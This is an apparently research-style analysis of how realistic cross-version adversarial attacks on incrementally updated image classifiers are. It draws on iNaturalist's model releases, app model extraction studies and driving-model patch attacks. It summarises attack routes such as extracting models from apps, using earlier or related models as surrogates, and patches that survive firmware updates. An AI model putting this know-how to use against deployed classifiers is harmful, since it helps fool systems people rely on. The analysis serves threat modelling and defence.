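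Amazon needed to tell its video customers about new labels before the switch, but the owner of a medical classifier may have nobody outside the company who needs that warning. The owner could publish the current version's classes and release date, and share the next version's class list only with the few people planning it. A contractor hired to label this month's scans would get only this month's classes. This wouldn't protect against an attacker who can guess the next disease or who doesn't care which class suffers, but it would take the owner very little effort.

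## Whether an attacker can hold an earlier version of the model

Clara's attack depends mainly on her copy of f_3. The owner might have published the model or shipped it inside a product, or someone might have leaked it. She might instead have built an imitation by querying f_3.

An owner who publishes f_3 will often publish f_5 too, and an attacker can then compute gradients on the target itself. Open release leads to a cross-stage attack only if the owner later stops publishing or someone trains a private model from a public one. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes training private models from public ones as common in mobile apps.

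Leaks and thefts by insiders are hard to count because an owner who discovers one has little reason to announce it, but some become public. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA online, about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. For a private classifier, an employee who leaves after stage 3 with a copy of the model probably fits Kim and Lee's assumptions best, because that person has the exact weights from an earlier stage, knows which classes were added when, and can't see the current version.

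An imitation of an earlier model is easier to get than the model itself. *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies that trained substitute models on the behaviour of Android apps and used them to fool the apps' own models. But an imitation of f_3 learns to reproduce its answers without recovering its weights, so it is an ordinary black-box surrogate. If Clara can still query the service, she would do better to imitate f_5. An imitation of f_3 is useful mainly to someone who has since lost access to the service.

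### Models shipped in apps

A model that runs on a phone has to be stored there, where the phone's owner can examine it. Huang and colleagues consider examining the model more practical for an attacker than controlling the inputs to someone else's phone. The company can replace the model in the next release of the app, but it can't recall the copies people already have, so anyone who keeps a copy will then have an earlier version.

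*NeuroDeX* (2025) reports that Sun and colleagues found that 41 percent of apps with machine learning didn't protect their models at all, and that 66 percent of the protected models could still be extracted. If the same percentage applies to protected apps, an attacker could recover the models in about 80 percent of all the apps (41 + 0.66 × 59). A later tool, DeMistify, extracted models automatically and got 82.73 percent of them to run.

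Apps usually contain versions of models that can only make predictions, so an attacker who can run one may still be unable to compute the gradients used to attack it. Researchers have built tools that restore this ability. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reports that one such tool, TIM, found potential vulnerabilities to adversarial inputs in 47 percent of the commercial apps tested. Huang and colleagues point out that companies can also make recovery harder with their own encryption or unusual software.

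They add that an attacker may have the weights and still be unable to get an altered image into a victim's camera. This makes it much harder to attack a stranger's skin-cancer app, but it doesn't protect a service that accepts public uploads, because the attacker supplies the image.

The app studies also offer some evidence on whether having a model's ancestor helps an attacker. In Smart App Attack, researchers took models from apps, identified the public models they were trained from, and used those public models to build two-class models similar to the apps' own. Attacks made with these two-class models worked on 38 of 53 Android apps (72 percent). All 53 apps used transfer learning, which adapts an existing model to a new job, so this rate can't be generalized to all apps. The researchers also had the current models, whereas Clara does not.

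An earlier attack matched app models to similar ones on TensorFlow Hub, a public repository. According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, it had more than three times the success rate of blind attacks across ten apps. This comes closer than anything in Kim and Lee's paper to measuring how much a related surrogate helps an attacker. But the advantage may not be as large against class-incremental learners, because they have to keep their earlier classes, while a developer who adapts a public model usually replaces its classes.

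### iNaturalist's phone models

iNaturalist, whose class lists are public, keeps its full species models private. The page for its training software, *inatVisionTraining*, cites intellectual property and organisational policy, and offers only small models of about 500 taxa. Yet its phone apps contain much larger models, which suggest identifications through the camera without contacting a server.

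For some time these phone models lagged well behind the website's. In January 2026 the website moved to version 2.27, while the new iNaturalist app and its companion app, Seek, moved only from 2.17 to 2.20. iNaturalist (2026) said that suggestions from the server would always use the newest model. A user could therefore have version 2.20 on their phone and send photographs to version 2.27 on the server. The gap was wider in earlier years. In August 2022, Seek's camera was using a model from March 2020.

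This looks like the arrangement Kim and Lee assume, in which the attacker holds an old version of the model and targets a newer one. However, the phone model isn't an exact earlier version of the web model. When the iNaturalist app moved from 2.20 to 2.30 in July 2026, iNaturalist's July update said that the new phone model, like all its earlier ones, was "slightly simplified for mobile" and not exactly the same as the web's 2.30.

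Simplifying the model for phones also removed about a tenth of its classes. iNaturalist reported about 80,000 taxa for Seek's version of model 2.13, while the web version had 88,517, according to loarie. An attacker who read the web model's class list would therefore have the wrong list for the surrogate.

How the phone model was made matters more to an attacker than how many classes it lacks. If iNaturalist shrinks the web model by storing its weights less precisely, the two models should have nearly the same gradients, but if it trains a smaller network separately, they may share only training photographs. iNaturalist trained a separate network for an early version of Seek because the web model was far too large for a phone, according to its *Vision Model Updates*. It hasn't specified its current method in recent updates.

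Someone who kept the app from before the July update has a model related to the web's version 2.20, ten versions behind 2.30. The new phone model has the same version number as the web model it was simplified from, but it too will be related to an older version once the website updates its model.

An attacker may not need either one. iNaturalist lets people download its photographs and encourages them to train their own models on them, and outside researchers have published models trained on its data. A useful experiment would attack the same web model using a phone model and one of these published models as surrogates, then compare the results. If both worked equally well, the attacker would gain nothing by keeping an old app.

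### Releases that share a parent

Even the web models don't form the chain that the benchmarks assume, in which f_3 is trained from f_2 and f_4 from f_3. Before 2022, iNaturalist trained the whole network for each release. In August 2022, it announced that it had frozen most of the previous model's weights and trained only the last layer, which assigns the taxon (iNaturalist, 2022). It planned to train a full model about once a year and use the faster method in between.

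Six months later, iNaturalist's *A new Computer Vision Model (v2.1) including 1,770 new taxa* described how the releases were related. Versions 1.1 to 1.6 all came from the same source model, version 1.0, which had taken about four months to train, so version 1.5 was not built from version 1.4. Meanwhile, iNaturalist spent about nine months training a new source model, version 2.0, on 30 million photographs. The list of taxa was out of date by the time training finished, so iNaturalist never released version 2.0 but used it to produce version 2.1.

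Suppose two siblings share a frozen feature extractor φ, and release t has its own last layer W_t, with one row of weights per class. The class scores are W_t φ(x), and the gradient an attacker needs is

∇ₓJ = (∂φ/∂x)ᵀ W_tᵀ (p_t − e_y)

Here p_t is the list of probabilities the model gives to the classes, and e_y is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The first factor, which describes how each pixel affects the features, is the same for every sibling. Only W_t and p_t change. If an attacker alters a photograph of a heron so that its features resemble an egret's, the resemblance is exactly the same in the next release.

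Attacks between siblings might therefore transfer better than Kim and Lee's did, because Kim and Lee's learners kept changing the whole network. A new source model would remove that advantage. Outsiders can tell from the version number when the source model changes, so an attacker with version 1.4 could expect attacks made with it to work better against 1.6 than against 2.1.

In early 2023 iNaturalist expected to move to a version 3.0 source model within 9 to 12 months, but in July 2026 its version numbers still began with 2. If the numbering still means what it did in 2023, every release from 2.1 to 2.30 has the same source model, whose training began in 2022. However, iNaturalist may have changed how it numbers releases or how much of the network it trains each time. Its March 2024 *Some thoughts on ML accuracy* confirms that the monthly models shared a source model, but describes their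 training only as "fine-tuning", which could involve more than the last layer.

### Patches that outlive a software update

Cars also carry models out of the model owner's control. In *Beyond Crash*, an attacker drives ahead of a self-driving car and displays patterns on a screen to steer that car. The paper assumes, but doesn't demonstrate, that someone who knows the car's make and model can obtain the driving model's weights.

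To imitate a firmware update, the researchers made patches on one version of a driving model and used them against two others. One was the OpenDrive version, which has a different architecture. The other was the same OpenDrive version after 15 more passes through a set of driving data. They tested four routes:

| Target | Share of the attacker's route that the car followed (percent) | Patch changes that steered the car the intended way (percent) |
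|---|---|---|
| OpenDrive, original | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 84.72, 89.19, 73.22 |
| OpenDrive, fine-tuned | 100, 89.19, 100, 79.00 | 72.3, 75.90, 70.83, 73.22 |

The discussion in *Beyond Crash* reports 100 percent route-following, but that figure applies only to the original OpenDrive model. After fine-tuning, the car left the attacker's route early in two of the four cases, and average steering compliance fell from about 87 to 73 percent. This is good evidence that the attack can still work after an update, though so few routes give only weak evidence that updating weakens it.

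The surrogate was not an earlier version of either target, so the experiment did not test transfer between stages. The researchers had both the original OpenDrive model and the fine-tuned one, so they could have made patches on the first and used them on the second.

The update also didn't add any classes. These driving models predict the car's future positions, and a left turn means the same thing before and after fine-tuning. In a growing classifier, the added classes can shift the boundaries around an altered image. The driving attacker also watches how the car responds and changes the patch when the car drifts off course, but Clara makes no such corrections to her altered 3.

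### How the benchmarks cut up the data

According to *CLDyB* (2025), it is standard practice to give each class to only one stage, as Split-MNIST and Split-CIFAR100 do. In *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification*, Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025) add that the learner is supposed to have access only to the current task's data, and they question whether real problems look like this.

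iNaturalist's don't. Each monthly model trains on photographs of old and new taxa together, with at most 1,000 per taxon. For the western honey bee, which users have recorded more than 400,000 times, iNaturalist picks a different selection every month. A learner with 1,000 stored images for most of its common classes, and fresh ones whenever it wants them, has little in common with one that has to share 2,000 among 100 classes.

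The main limit here is computing time rather than storage. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) make the same observation in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* about language models that continue training on new text, where a limit on computation replaces the limit on stored examples. Some owners can't keep old data, for example because patients have not agreed to it, and the benchmarks describe their situation better.

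The steps are also much smaller than in the benchmarks. Version 2.27 of the iNaturalist model had about 1 percent more taxa than 2.26. In Split-CIFAR100, the second stage doubles the number of classes, and even the tenth adds 11 percent. The iNaturalist model had 55,000 taxa in 2022 and roughly twice as many by January 2026, so nearly four years of releases produced about the same proportional growth as the benchmark's second stage. An attack that still works after nine benchmark stages has been tested against far more growth than most real copies would face before becoming obsolete for other reasons.

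How a researcher divides the same data into tasks can change the results. Korte and colleagues trained a small network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, whose weights drifted along a fixed path. They divided the path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks and kept the amount of computation constant. With more tasks, the student did worse on the parts of the path least like the end and better on those most like it. Reversing the order reversed the pattern of errors, and shuffling removed it.

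Korte and colleagues note that researchers run Split-CIFAR100 with anything from 2 to 50 classes per task, and that two studies using it may not have trained on the same sequence. They didn't study attacks, but their finding is relevant because forgetting affects which images can easily fool the model. Kim and Lee used ten stages of ten classes, and their success rates might differ with 50 stages of two, even for the same learner and the same photographs.

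Korte and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey by Verwimp and colleagues, which concluded that most benchmarks represent extreme cases of continual learning. In *LibContinual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the benchmarks are too easy because they let a learner go over each stage's data repeatedly, don't control how much memory it uses, and assume that the classes within a stage are similar in kind. Many methods did significantly worse when the researchers removed these advantages.

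These criticisms are compatible because owners train their models under different conditions. A learner that sees each image once and has a strict memory budget will forget more than the benchmarks suggest, while iNaturalist's learner will forget less. Kim and Lee's results fall somewhere between the two, and there is no reason to think they represent the average for companies.

### What other kinds of update would do to an attack

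If the owner retrains the whole network from scratch on all the data, f_5 keeps none of f_3's weights, and the attack becomes an ordinary transfer attack between two models whose training data overlap heavily. Retraining may give the owner little protection, because PGD attacks from old versions of GDumb, which also restarts at every stage, still worked well on photographs. With full retraining, f_3 and f_5 would share even more training data, including every image of the digits 0 to 5.

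Full retraining has two opposing effects on a targeted attack. The retrained model doesn't inherit the earlier version's weights, so the old gradients should be less useful, and Liu and colleagues' attack did best against learners that preserved their old features. But a fully retrained model also hasn't forgotten the target class, so it can still give the answer the attacker wants. Which effect is larger would depend on how badly the incremental learner forgets.

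Blurred stages, in which old classes keep reappearing alongside new ones, should reduce forgetting. Korte and colleagues describe a study in which continued training of a language model matched full retraining when the new text mixed subjects, but gave poor results when the text arrived one subject at a time. If the model forgets less, an untargeted attacker loses the easy successes on half-forgotten classes, but the model should also change less between versions, which keeps an old copy useful for longer. A cross-stage experiment on blurred stages could show which effect matters more.

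Sometimes the classes change while the model stays the same. In late 2025, ornithologists' reference lists split one toucan species, *Pteroglossus torquatus*, in two. A user in the forum thread *iNaturalist bird recognition regressed in the last month or so* explained that both new species would map to the old class until the next model update. Until then, the model's answer for a photograph could become wrong without any attack, even if the answer stayed the same. Kim and Lee's success rate assumes that each image keeps one true label, so a researcher who tested iNaturalist would first have to decide which year's species list to use.

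A targeted attack fails once its target class is removed, since the model can no longer give that answer. But most of the taxa that disappeared in iNaturalist's *A new computer vision model including 4,717 new taxa* (2022) had only been renamed or refined. A renamed class keeps the same photographs, so an old perturbation may produce the new name just as well. When a species replaces its genus, the new class covers only part of the old one, and the model may or may not assign the perturbed image to it.

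Removing a class matters for an untargeted attack when the original image belongs to that class. The model then misclassifies the image with or without the perturbation, so the image isn't counted under Kim and Lee's definition. Removing a different class eliminates one possible wrong answer, which makes almost no difference when there are 100,000 others.

### How realistic each kind of knowledge is

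In the table, "common" means an ordinary outsider can often get the item, "occasional" means access depends on what the owner publishes or ships, and "rare" means access usually takes a leak or an insider. These ratings are judgements based on a small number of cases. One of them, iNaturalist, describes its training publicly, and companies that don't may update their models quite differently.

| Item | Rating | Case behind the rating |
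|---|---|---|
| Classes known so far | Common | iNaturalist and Amazon publish theirs, and anyone with a copy of a model can usually work them out. Private face-recognition systems are an exception. |
| Order in which classes came | Occasional | iNaturalist's release posts link to the taxa added each time. Without such posts, an attacker has to watch the service from the start. |
| Classes still to come | Occasional | Photo counts make many of iNaturalist's predictable, and Amazon told video customers about new labels before the switch. |
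| Update timing, in advance | Occasional | Amazon gave its video customers a date. iNaturalist aims for a release every month or two but has missed by months. |
| A model shipped in an app, which becomes an earlier version after the next update | Common | Sun and colleagues found 41 percent of apps with machine learning unprotected, and many of the rest recoverable. |
| The public parent of a private model | Occasional | Smart App Attack exploited such parents in 38 of 53 apps that used transfer learning. |
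| A simplified relative of a model on a server | Occasional | iNaturalist's phone app had version 2.20 while its server had 2.27. |
| The exact weights of an earlier stage of a model kept on a server | Rare | iNaturalist keeps its full models private. A departing employee could have a copy. |
| Training method | Occasional | iNaturalist has described its source models and transfer learning, though not how it simplifies models for phones. |
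| Training data | Occasional | iNaturalist's photographs are open to anyone, but most companies keep their data secret. |
| Exact earlier weights together with the class schedule, as Kim and Lee assume | Rare | iNaturalist comes close, with a largely public schedule and simplified models on phones. An insider could have both. |
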